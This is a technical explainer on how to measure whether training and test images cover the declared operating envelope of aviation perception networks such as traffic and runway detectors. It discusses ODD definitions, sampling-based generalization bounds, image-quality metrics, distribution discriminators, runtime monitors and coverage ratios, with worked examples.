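# Coverage metrics for the input space of aviation perception models

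## What it means for data to cover a declared operating envelope

An aviation perception model is software, usually a neural network, that detects things such as other aircraft or the corners of a runway in images from a camera on an aircraft. Developers train it on labeled images, adjusting the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. Authorities approve such a model for stated conditions, such as daylight and good visibility, so the developer has to show that the training and test images come from all of those conditions. Coverage metrics measure how well the images represent them.

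*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a traffic detector of this kind. It is a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The detector finds airborne objects, including aircraft that carry no equipment to broadcast their position. A camera on the nose takes a 12-megapixel colour image, 4290 by 2800 pixels. Ordinary software masks out parts of the aircraft, normalises the colours and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels (54 tiles cover the image without overlap). A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an entire picture, then processes each tile. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a category such as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker,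 also ordinary software, links boxes from successive images into tracks and passes on each object's position, size and time to collision.

Only the network in the middle learns from data, so coverage matters for its inputs, which are tiles rather than flights or full camera images. Most tiles contain only sky or ground.

### Why code coverage is no help

Engineers judge the thoroughness of tests on conventional avionics partly by structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests execute. An unexecuted branch often indicates a missing test. For example, a branch that handles a failed sensor runs only if a test includes a failed sensor. This inference doesn't hold for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a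 single test case can yield 100% coverage. The network performs the same multiplications and additions, with different numbers, whether the image tile shows a helicopter in haze or an empty sky.

Trying every input is also infeasible. A tile holds 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible tiles, nearly all of them meaningless noise. A developer can instead describe the conditions under which real tiles arise and compare the images with that description.

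### The envelope, the space and two properties of a dataset

The standard term for an operating envelope is operational design domain (ODD). EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, since followed by the agency's proposal for detailed specifications, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component is designed to function as intended. In practice, an ODD is a list of measurable operating parameters, such as altitude or distance to traffic, each with a range and a distribution. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For instance, the permitted pitch range could be narrower at low altitude.

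EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions of the learned component, which refine the system's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses "ODD" for the system level. They also explain that the list of conditions needs distributions as well as ranges, because a statistical claim about performance on unseen data holds only if those data come from the same distribution as the data used to support the claim.

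The operating space is the set of all inputs that can arise within the ODD, and the probability of each. A camera's operating space can't be written on a page as an ODD can, because two tiles with the same altitude, distance and time of day can look nothing alike.

EASA's glossary then gives two properties that a dataset should have. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the actual input space. Neither property implies the other. Suppose that 90% of encounters in service happen against sky, 9.9% against terrain and 0.1% against water, and that background is the only parameter:

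- Dataset A has 333 images of each background: complete, but not representative.
- Dataset B has 90 images against sky, 10 against terrain and none against water: as representative as 100 images can be, but not complete.

Fair random sampling can easily produce a dataset like B. A random draw of 100 encounters contains no water about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100), and a draw of 1,000 still has a 37% chance of missing it. Any argument for sampling at random from the operating space, including the one in the EASA and Daedalean studies, has to account for this.

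The definition of completeness depends heavily on the word "sufficiently," which EASA ties to the data quality requirements that the applicant writes. A claim that a dataset is complete therefore means little until one has read those requirements.

### A declared envelope for the traffic detector

Cima and colleagues propose one envelope, with the same operating conditions whether the detector advises a pilot or provides input to a fully autonomous flight computer. In the table below, "ownship" is the aircraft that carries the camera, and the right-hand column gives each entry's expected effect on the picture.

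| Parameter | Declared value | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules and weather | Visual flight rules, in daytime weather good enough for them | Puts a floor under light and visibility |
| Airspace | Classes D, E, F and G | Indirect, through the mix of traffic |
| Lowest ownship altitude | 300 ft above ground | Limits how close the terrain comes |
| Highest ownship altitude | At least 15,000 ft above ground and 25,000 ft above sea level | Changes the scale and look of the terrain |
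| Ownship pitch | −30° to 30° | Moves the horizon up or down |
| Ownship roll | −60° to 60° | Tilts the horizon |
| Field of view | 66° in elevation by 220° in azimuth | Fixes the directions from which images come |
| Time of day | 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset | Limits how low the sun stands |
| Minimum detection distance | 10 m | Caps the apparent size of a target |
| Operating temperature | −15 °C to +55 °C | Little; mostly a matter for the hardware |

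This list is an odd description of what a camera will record. It includes temperature but omits the background behind the other aircraft and the contrast between them, although detecting a white glider in front of bright cloud is a different problem from detecting it in front of dark forest. The list has a minimum detection distance but no maximum, so it does not limit how small a target may appear. It also omits haze within the permitted weather and dirt on the lens.

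Time of day is a loose proxy for the sun's position relative to the camera, which is what matters optically. At the equinox, one hour after sunrise, the sun is about 15 degrees above the horizon at the equator but only about 7 degrees at 60 degrees north. At any hour, it may be directly ahead of the aircraft or behind it, depending on the heading.

These gaps are reasonable in a concept of operations, which describes the whole system from its users' point of view. Image-specific parameters belong in the network's narrower ODD, where EASA expects developers to add parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA's runway detector example starts with altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, then adds brightness and contrast for the camera. Still, anyone who computed coverage from the table alone could accept a dataset in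 which every target is a dark shape on a blue sky.

A background parameter is difficult to add because no instrument on the aircraft reports what is behind the target, such as water. The model receives this information only through the image. Werner and colleagues, using weather as their example, argue that such conditions must still appear in the ODD and in the collected data. In practice, this means that a person or another program has to label every image. The labels will also be coarse. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds, and a single label, "terrain", has to include ploughed fields, suburbs and snow.

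### A toy envelope for worked examples

Real envelopes have too many parameters to work through by hand, so the numerical examples from here on use an invented envelope with five. It is for the same task as the traffic detector's envelope and includes some parameters that the detector's table omits.

| Operating parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 10–500 m, 500 m–1 km, 1–2 km, 2–4 km |
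| Background | Sky, cloud, terrain, water |
| Sun position | Ahead of the camera, to the side, behind |
| Aircraft type | Fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone |
| Visibility | Clear, hazy |

Choosing one value for each parameter gives a cell, for example "rotorcraft at 1–2 km, against water, sun ahead, hazy". There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 cells. The simplest coverage metric, the coverage ratio, is the share of these cells that contain at least one image.

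Even for this toy envelope, someone has to decide which cells to include. If three cameras like the one above split the 220-degree field evenly, each pixel spans about 0.017 degrees. A light aircraft 10 m across would then be about 67 pixels wide at 500 m and 8 pixels wide at 4 km. A drone half a metre across would be less than one pixel wide at 2 km and beyond, and probably no developer should promise to detect it there. A real ODD would probably exclude those cells, but the toy envelope keeps all 288 to simplify the arithmetic.

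### Where a data point can lie

Not every image that falls in a cell should count toward coverage, and some conditions at the edge of the envelope need more than a nearby image. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort data by its position relative to the operational design domain (ODD). Their example is a model used during takeoff whose ODD has two parameters, Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4 and altitude from 0 to 15,000 ft. The last column of the table shows how their categories apply to coverage counts.

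| Category | Definition | Takeoff example | Consequence for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD's distribution | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Counts; the model must generalise here |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Needs data at the limit itself, beyond an image in the outermost interval |
| Feasible corner case | At a vertex of the ODD, within the intended function | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Needs data where limits coincide |
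| Infeasible corner case | Extreme values whose combination lies outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists | Drop the combination from the total |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Does not count, but may show that the ODD is too narrow |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only through a data-handling error | The same point after a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft | Inflates the count until someone finds the error |
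| Novelty | Inside by the declared parameters, but outside if the ODD had a parameter that it lacks | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature undeclared | Inflates the count, and no check on the declared parameters can reveal it |

The paper defines a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at an extreme. That would include every edge case, yet the paper also describes the categories as disjoint. Its worked corner cases all have two parameters at their limits, so the intended wording is presumably "two or more".

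Which category a point falls into depends on the envelope. In the example, the component that contains the model must work down to −1,300 ft to serve airfields below sea level, but the developers lack data from such places and restrict the model to 0 ft and above. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is then an edge case for the model but a nominal point for the component. A coverage figure is therefore ambiguous unless its ODD is stated. Shrinking the envelope to the region where data exist raises the figure even if no images are added.

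For the traffic detector, a roll of exactly 60 degrees is an edge case, and a roll of 60 degrees with a pitch of 30 degrees is a feasible corner case. In flight recordings, a continuous quantity almost never equals its limit, so a developer needs a tolerance (perhaps 59 to 60 degrees) and probably flights or simulations made for the purpose. Some corners can occur in very few places. An aircraft can be 300 ft above the ground and 25,000 ft above sea level only over terrain at 24,700 ft, which is found only in the high mountains of Asia. A unit error can easily produce an inlier. If a height of 250 ft, which is below the permitted minimum, is recorded in a field that other software reads as metres, the image enters the dataset with a height of 820 ft, within the permitted range.

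Kaakai and colleagues require that training data exclude outliers, inliers and novelties. A range check is enough to find outliers, and careful data management should catch most inliers. Novelties are harder to detect, because any known feature of the data that revealed them would already be a parameter of the ODD. For example, a batch of tiles might come from a camera with insects smeared across the lens. If altitude, time of day and weather were all within limits, the tiles would fill cells like any others, though the designers would have excluded a fouled lens had they thought of it. To address this, Kaakai and colleagues propose identifying the parameters thoroughly at the start.

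A declared envelope can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, which makes those takeoffs outliers under the declared envelope. If the product was always meant to serve cargo aircraft, the error is in the envelope rather than the data. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers from service and widen the ODD where necessary. Developers then need to recompute every coverage ratio based on the old envelope, and the new ratios are usually lower.

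EASA's glossary defines edge and corner cases by rarity, whereas Kaakai and colleagues define them by extremes. For EASA, an edge case is a situation that is rare with respect to one parameter, and a corner case is rare with respect to at least two. The two definitions will often select the same images for roll angle, since steep banks are uncommon. They differ for background, because sky, cloud, terrain and water have no order and hence no extremes. Kaakai and colleagues' definition therefore yields no edge cases for background, while under EASA's a target against water qualifies if such encounters are rare enough. The difference matters for measurement because a developer can list the extremes from the declared ranges alone, but needs to know how often each condition occurs in flight to find the rare situations.

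## The EASA and Daedalean argument for sampling from the operating space

The argument that EASA and Daedalean developed in two joint studies on learning assurance, completed in 2020 and 2021, also depends on how often each condition occurs in flight. Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a component that learns its behaviour from data. EASA and Daedalean argued that errors measured during development put a limit on the errors to expect in service, provided that the developer's images and the images in service come from the same operating space in the same proportions. Coverage metrics are a way to check whether they do.

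The first study's example was a system that guides an aircraft to a runway, and the second study, by Cima and colleagues, used the traffic detector. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) then applied the argument to a working landing system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They had over 200,000 hand-labelled images from 14 airports, so the argument can be partly tested against their results.

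### From measured error to expected error

A network could in principle memorise its training images and fail on everything else. Statistical learning theory addresses this with generalization bounds, which have roughly this form:

expected error < measured error + ε

The expected error is the average over the whole operating space, with each image weighted by its probability. The measured error is the average over the developer's dataset. The developer picks the error measure, for example 1 for an aircraft missed and 0 for an aircraft found. The margin ε shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The inequality can still fail, with probability δ, if the developer happens to draw a misleading dataset, and a smaller δ requires a larger ε.

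One way to calculate ε uses only the training data and the complexity of the network. For deep networks the resulting limits are very weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a proof of just over 5% accuracy for a network that classifies 65% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They therefore prefer to run the finished network on images that it has never seen. If its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then for n images

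ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, about 4.05 when δ is one in 100 million. Balduzzi and colleagues express errors as multiples of the uncertainty that the network itself outputs, and cautiously assume that σ is below 5. This gives an ε of 0.29 for 10,000 images and 0.029 for a million, so dividing the margin by ten takes a hundred times as many images. By their estimate, a million images would require 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at 6 frames per second, and then about six weeks' work by 20 annotators.

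Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect a test set. For illustration, they assumed that a hypothetical million test images would show the same average errors as their validation images, which came in sets of about 2,000. They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were biased, most likely for lack of training data. That is reasonable in a worked example, but in a real approval the omitted runway would be the one of most interest, and a bound calculated without it applies only to an operating space that excludes it.

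The formula also requires the training, validation and test images, as well as the images in service, to be independent draws from the operating space. Cima and colleagues call this a double-sided requirement. If an aircraft flies outside the declared conditions, the bound no longer applies, however good the dataset was.

### What "uniformly" means

Cima and colleagues require that the data be "sampled uniformly" from the operating space, meaning that each image's chance of entering the dataset matches its probability in operation. For the backgrounds in the earlier example (90% sky, 9.9% terrain and 0.1% water), a uniform sample of 1,000 images contains about 900 of sky, 99 of terrain and 1 of water, rather than 333 of each.

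A developer may still want the even dataset to see more than one image of water. The plain average of the errors then no longer estimates the expected error, but the developer can recover the estimate by calculating the error for each background separately and weighting the three results by 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

A representative sample can miss a rare condition by chance, so a real dataset can be representative without being complete. Balduzzi and colleagues describe representativeness as a stronger requirement than completeness, which would be true of an unlimited dataset, where every condition with a nonzero probability eventually appears.

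The bound can hold even then, because it limits only an average. Suppose a detector misses 2% of aircraft against sky and terrain, and every aircraft against water. If about 0.1% of aircraft appear against water, its overall miss rate is 2.1%, barely higher than without the defect. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that averages over the whole space can hide weak regions, and suggest studying average errors over subsets. Each subset then needs enough images of its own, which random sampling doesn't provide for rare conditions. So the sampling argument doesn't remove the need to count images in particular cells.

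### Testing a few numbers instead of the whole image

To use the bound, a developer has to show that the images were drawn from the operating space. Showing this directly is infeasible because the space of possible tiles has 786,432 dimensions, one for each colour value in a tile, and many statistical methods for comparing distributions fail with far fewer. Cutting each dimension in half would produce about 10 to the power of 236,740 boxes, and nearly every photograph would be alone in its box. Realistic images also occupy only a small part of the space, and nobody can write down the shape of that part. Cima and colleagues give the example of all the images that a camera could capture over Switzerland within the operating conditions.

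Their remedy is a projection, a rule that turns each image into a few numbers, such as the altitude and the average brightness. If a dataset is a correct sample of the operating space, the projected dataset is a correct sample of the projected space. A developer can check the projected dataset with ordinary goodness-of-fit tests, which compare observed proportions with expected ones.

The inference holds in only one direction. Suppose the operating space contains four equally likely kinds of image, showing either a white or a dark aircraft against either sky or terrain. The projection keeps the background and discards the aircraft's colour, so about half the images in a correct sample should have a sky background and half a terrain background.

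- A dataset of 100 images has 80 against sky and 20 against terrain. Correct sampling would produce 80 or more against sky less than once in a billion tries, so the developer can conclude that the sampling was wrong.
- Another dataset has 50 white aircraft against sky and 50 white aircraft against terrain. The projection matches perfectly, yet dark aircraft, half of the operating space, are missing.

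A failed test is therefore strong evidence against the dataset. Cima and colleagues say that the chance that a dataset is adequate if it passes depends on the quality of the projection, which they would ideally like to quantify. They describe several kinds of projection, and the ones that capture more of the image are generally harder to interpret.

### Explicit operating parameters

The simplest projection keeps the parameters people have listed, such as altitude, speed, time of day and location. Developers can often take the expected distributions of these parameters from the description of the planned operations, and anyone can understand a failed check. If 40% of flights should take place below 1,000 ft and only 5% of the images come from there, the developer knows to collect more images below 1,000 ft.

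This method catches only what somebody thought to list. Cima and colleagues name human bias as its weakness, and add that it works only for a fairly small number of dimensions. Balduzzi and colleagues list 16 parameters for the landing system:

- **Position and orientation:** lateral deviation, glide slope, distance, azimuth, pitch and roll.
- **Environment:** sun elevation, sun azimuth, weather, season and whether the runway lights are on.
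- **Runway and surroundings:** background, runway width, runway length, runway type and whether other runways are in view.

Even with two values each, 16 parameters have 65,536 combinations, so a developer can't realistically compare the full joint distribution with the data. Checking each parameter separately is much easier but can miss serious faults.

An old story about a tank detector illustrates this. In the version Cima and colleagues mention, which they call folklore, the detector relied solely on the time of day. Suppose the developers had 200 photographs, with all the tanks photographed in the morning and all the empty scenes in the afternoon, but in operation tanks are present half the time at any hour. The table gives the number of photographs, with the number expected from correct sampling in brackets.

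| | Tank | No tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 100 (50) | 0 (50) | 100 (100) |
| Afternoon | 0 (50) | 100 (50) | 100 (100) |
| Total | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 200 (200) |

The totals look right, since half the photographs are from the morning and half contain a tank. The problem shows only in the four inner entries. A network that learned to answer "tank" for morning light would be right on every photograph, including any held back for testing, but right only half the time in operation. The generalization bound would correctly limit the error on further photographs collected in the same way, but it would not apply to the operating space.

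Cima and colleagues conclude that the data violate a very simple requirement, a correct joint distribution of time of day and presence of a tank. That's true, but a developer has to think of checking this pair. A list of operating parameters might well leave out the presence of a tank, because it is the answer the network should give rather than a condition of flight. Comparing each parameter with the correct answer, as well as with the other parameters, would catch faults of this kind.

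Some faults don't correspond to any parameter a person would be likely to list. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector that misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a roughly triangular part, like a cone. They propose looking for such faults by examining the trained network with explainability methods, such as generating images that produce an especially strong response. These methods can provide evidence of a fault but can't prove there is none.

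Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that a separate team should ideally build the test set from the written requirements. If the two teams produced very different images, they would discover that the requirements are ambiguous. But if both teams overlooked dirt on the lens, their datasets would agree and the gap would remain.

### Image quality metrics

An operating parameter can also describe the image itself. Cima and colleagues call these parameters image quality metrics and give three examples. Brightness is the average pixel intensity. Contrast is the standard deviation of the pixel intensities in a greyscale version of the image. Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are; the usual formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each level. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a blank image to 8 bits if all 256 levels are equally common.

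These metrics need no human labels, and they respond to conditions that flight instruments do not record, such as a camera pointing into the sun. The developer decides which values are acceptable and how they should be distributed, then checks whether the datasets meet those criteria. The invented greyscale tiles below show how the metrics behave.

| Tile | Brightness | Contrast | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
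| Blank sky, every pixel at level 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half the pixels at level 50, half at 200 | 125 | 75 | 1 bit |
| Very dark tile, levels 10 to 14 equally common | 12 | 1.4 | 2.3 bits |
| The same dark tile after normalization | 125 | 75 | 2.3 bits |

The traffic detector normalizes every image before the network receives it, rescaling the pixel values to a fixed average and standard deviation. After this step, the dark tile in the last row has the same brightness and contrast as an ordinary one, so checking those two parameters would no longer distinguish it. But the tile still has only five grey levels, now about 53 apart, and a sensor error of one level has also grown to 53 levels. Cima and colleagues argue more generally that normalizing an out-of-range image only moves the problem to another parameter, perhaps one that nobody is tracking. The developer should therefore measure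 brightness and contrast before normalization, or track the scaling factor as a parameter.

None of the three metrics depends on where the pixels are. The second tile would have the same values whether it showed dark ground under a bright sky or a fine checkerboard. For more information about texture, Cima and colleagues point to the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often pairs of grey levels occur next to each other.

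They also recommend computing the metrics on parts of the image, because an aircraft can appear anywhere in it. Suppose the sun saturates one of the 54 tiles in a camera image, giving it a brightness of 255, while the other tiles average 120. The average brightness of the whole image is 122.5, which looks normal, but the network can't detect anything in the saturated tile.

Even a tile is large compared with a distant aircraft. If a light aircraft at 4 km covers about 20 pixels and is 100 levels darker than an otherwise blank sky, the contrast of its tile is less than one level. A metric for how well the aircraft stands out has to use a small window around it. A developer can compute this metric for labelled images, where the aircraft's position is known, but a monitor in flight can't compute it for an aircraft that the network has missed.

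### The distribution discriminator

For aspects of the images that neither kind of parameter captures, the 2020 study proposed a "distribution discriminator", a program that decides whether an image belongs to the operating space and must meet requirements set in advance. It can use features learned by a network such as an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Training on unlabelled images avoids the work of labelling, so the developer can use far more images than for the detector itself.

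Cima and colleagues consider this approach more powerful than a list of parameters and less subject to human bias, but also less transparent. It's hard to say what a learned feature stands for, or how its values should be distributed in operation. A developer can measure how much of the image the features preserve, for instance from the reconstruction error, but has no such general measure for a handwritten list.

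A discriminator can reject an image that belongs to the operating space or accept one that does not. The second error is the dangerous one because no performance guarantee applies to the accepted image, so Cima and colleagues ask for a careful estimate of how often it happens.

Balduzzi and colleagues built and tested a detector of this kind for the landing system. One network finds runways and cuts out a small image, or crop, around each. Four other networks estimate the runway's geometry from the crop. The four share the same design but started training from different random weights, so they tend to disagree on unfamiliar images. The score for a crop combines this disagreement with the uncertainty that each network outputs, and the system rejects crops whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows error rates calculated from the published precision and recall, with thresholds given as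 multiples of the 99th percentile of the training scores.

| Threshold | Runway crops wrongly rejected | Accepted crops with no runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 0.9% | 12.4% |

These are good results for the task, but they do not give the estimate that Cima and colleagues want. The right-hand column is a share of the accepted crops, so it depends on how many false crops were in the test and differs from the share of false crops that get through. The test also included only one type of false crop, mistakes that the runway-finding network made in flight. Balduzzi and colleagues say an evaluation should also include other types, such as unfamiliar environments and image aberrations, which the table does not cover.

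In the wrongly rejected images that Balduzzi and colleagues show, the runways are hard to see, very distant or very close. These images are at the boundary of the operational domain, so a developer who used this detector to clean a dataset would remove many of the edge cases that the dataset most needs.

A discriminator that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly could still miss errors by the network, because networks also fail on familiar images. Experiments in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) showed that very good detection of unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing how well monitors detect such data does not identify the one that best detects errors.

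Guaranteeing a detection rate for unknown kinds of input also requires an assumption about them. The method in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) uses a clean dataset and an unlabelled one containing some unfamiliar examples, and requires an upper limit on the share that are unfamiliar. To see why, suppose a detector flags 3.5% of clean images and 5% of images from service. If 2% of the service images are unfamiliar, the detector must be catching about 79% of them (0.98 × 3.5% + 0.02 × 79% ≈ 5%). If 4% are unfamiliar, it is catching only 41%. An aircraft developer would have to justify the limit from experience in service, which a new product doesn't have.

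### Consecutive frames are not independent draws

The bound requires independent images, but frames from the same video are far from independent. At 6 frames per second, a developer could collect 1,000 images of an aircraft against water in less than three minutes by following one helicopter along a coast. The images would fill the right cells and might match the expected proportions, but they would all show the same helicopter and stretch of water in the same light. A projection that leaves out which flight each image came from can't reveal this dependence.

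Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in the five geometric quantities they list remained correlated for about three seconds on average, or 18 frames. The usual correction treats a million such frames as equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, which increases the margin ε from 0.029 to about 0.12.

The correction accounts only for dependence between images from the same approach. Images from different approaches to the same runway are also similar, as a comparison of validation sets shows. One set contained random frames held back from the training recordings, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Another contained images of runways absent from the training data. The table gives errors in one of the six quantities, the distance in the image from the runway's vanishing point to its near end.

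| | Held-back frames | New runways |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels |
| 95th percentile of error | 18.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |
| Errors within one standard deviation, as estimated by the network | 76% | 27% |

The typical error was about 11 times larger on new runways. A developer who split the recordings at random by frame would have measured the smaller error and applied the bound to it, even though the system is meant for runways in general. For that use, the number of independent examples is probably closer to the number of runways than to the number of frames.

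If the network's uncertainty estimates were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation. On new runways (the last row), only 27% did, so the network was badly overconfident. A discriminator that relies on these estimates may therefore be least reliable on the least familiar images.

Dependence also affects how risky a given average error rate is in flight. The landing system drops a runway from its tracker after a set number of consecutive misses. For a network that misses 10% of frames, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a 1.6% probability of losing track within five minutes if the limit is five misses, and about 1 in 6 million if it is ten. They assume independent misses for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations. If misses persisted for three seconds, as the errors in runway geometry did, a single streak of misses would exceed either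 limit. Cima and colleagues expect such streaks where training data are sparse or the task is inherently harder, so gaps in coverage can cause failures that a tracker can't smooth out.

### Steps missing from the public studies

The argument also depends on knowing the operational distribution, which neither public report determines. Balduzzi and colleagues plot the distribution of their images but leave the comparison with operations to a "production-level analysis". Cima and colleagues name suitable parameters for the traffic detector but give no distributions or acceptance thresholds.

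The full second report may contain more than the public extract. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) gives the full report's length as 136 pages, and the extract had 113. The extract omits the sections on combining the network with the tracker and on integrating the full system, for confidentiality. Any account of how an average error per image becomes a failure rate per encounter would have to be in those sections. Cima and colleagues added a previously withheld appendix in January 2024, but it covers graphics processors. Outsiders can therefore check the logic of the sampling argument but not whether it succeeded for the traffic detector.

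### Running the checks in flight

Because the requirement is double-sided, the same checks are useful after the system enters service. A monitor that examines a single image can check only whether the image lies within the expected range, or how unusual it is. Testing whether conditions occur in the right proportions requires recordings from many flights.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), using a drone in place of an air taxi. A neural network searched images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, who were represented by puppets. If it found any, the aircraft had to abort the landing.

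The aircraft could operate up to 100 m above the ground and at up to 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of the normal position. These limits matter because people cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, and tilt changes a person's outline. Torens and colleagues also confined the drone to mapped areas of the airfield, where they could assume a consistent background. This can replace a background parameter because a position sensor can check it, but it works only for an aircraft that always flies in the same area.

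The monitor also uses four image metrics: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It compares each with fixed limits, which exclude very dark or extremely blurred images, and with the distribution of the same metric in the training images. The second comparison can detect images that are clear but differ from everything in training. According to Torens and colleagues, the flight results indicate that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety. The evidence comes from one small aircraft at one airfield in good weather, so it is more useful for judging whether such a monitor is feasible than for estimating how many dangerous images it would miss.

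Torens and colleagues set the ODD limits from the available training data and engineering judgment. The monitor therefore keeps operations within the conditions that the data represent, but it can't establish that the data represent all the conditions in which an air taxi needs to land. An air taxi that receives a warning can go to another landing site, but if a traffic detector's image is too dark or too unusual, any nearby aircraft still has to be detected by other means.

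## Dividing the operating parameters into cells

Random sampling tends to miss rare conditions, so a developer needs to find out which ones are absent. The simplest way is to divide the number of cells that contain data by the total number of cells, which gives the coverage ratio. Anyone can check the count, and each empty cell specifies the conditions for a flight that would fill it. But each added parameter multiplies the number of cells, which soon exceeds the number of samples in any dataset a developer could afford to collect.

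### The coverage ratio

Balduzzi and colleagues define the ratio for an ODD with m continuous parameters, such as distance, and p discrete ones, such as season. They cut each continuous range into n equal intervals. If the discrete parameters have D₁, D₂, …, Dₚ categories, then

number of cells = nᵐ × D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₚ

In the toy envelope, distance is the only continuous parameter and the categories of the others have 72 combinations, so the formula gives 4¹ × 72 = 288 cells. Suppose a developer's images fill all of them except two groups:

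- There are no images in haze with the sun ahead, which leaves 4 distances × 4 backgrounds × 3 aircraft types = 48 cells empty.
- There are no images of drones beyond 1 km, which leaves 2 distances × 4 backgrounds × 3 sun positions × 2 visibilities = 48 cells empty.

Eight cells belong to both groups, so 88 are empty and the coverage ratio is 200/288, or 69%. The developer might then narrow the ODD to exclude drones more than 2 km away, because they are less than a pixel wide. That removes 24 empty cells and raises the ratio to 200/264, or 76%, without adding any images.

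The toy envelope's distance intervals are unequal, which departs from the definition. Four equal intervals would each be about 1 km long, and the nearest would run from 10 m to just over 1 km. A single image at any distance in that range would fill the cell, even though a light aircraft is larger than a whole tile at the near end and only about 33 pixels wide at the far end. If each interval ended at twice the distance at which it began, apparent size would change by at most a factor of two within it. The toy envelope's nearest interval, 10–500 m, is still much too long by this standard. Doubling from 10 m to 4 km would take nine intervals, giving the envelope 648 cells.

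### More cells than images

The landing system has six continuous parameters for the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10⁶ cells. Balduzzi and colleagues had 200,000 labelled images, which could fill at most 20% of the cells, and only if no two images shared a cell. Images distributed uniformly at random would fill about 18% (1 − e^−0.2), because some would share a cell.

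Images from recorded flights cover far fewer cells than the same number of randomly scattered images would. An approach takes about 90 seconds, which yields 540 images at 6 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly always in the same cell. A dataset of 200,000 images represents about 370 approaches. If each approach passed through 50 cells that no other approach reached, the dataset would cover 18,500 cells, less than 2% of the total.

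Larger intervals reduce the number of cells only to a limited extent. Suppose a developer divides the range of each of the landing system's ten continuous parameters into just two intervals, and the other six parameters distinguish four kinds of weather, four seasons, six backgrounds, three runway types, runway lights on or off, and other runways in view or not. The grid still has about 1.2 million cells (1,024 × 1,152).

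Checking one parameter at a time avoids the multiplication but, as in the tank example, can hide missing combinations. In the toy envelope, four images can include every distance, background, sun position, aircraft type and visibility. Each parameter then has 100% coverage on its own, but the images fill only 4 of the 288 cells, or 1.4%.

### Gaps in a real runway dataset

Balduzzi and colleagues looked for gaps in the data for their landing system by plotting most of the parameters in pairs.

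| Parameters | Where the data are | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral deviation and glide slope | Small deviations, glide slopes of 3.5° to 4.5° | Steep approaches from well off the centreline |
| Azimuth and distance | Small azimuth angles | Large azimuth angles very close to the runway |
| Sun elevation and azimuth | All sun azimuths | Sun higher than 70° |
| Weather and season | Mostly favourable weather | Poor weather |
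| Runway width and length | A wide range of sizes | Runways wider than 50 m, and very long, narrow ones |
| Background | Includes plains and water, common around Florida airfields | Desert |

The team concludes that the data are not complete enough, which it had expected for a project of this size. The plots still helped the team decide what to record next, because it repeated the analysis during the project.

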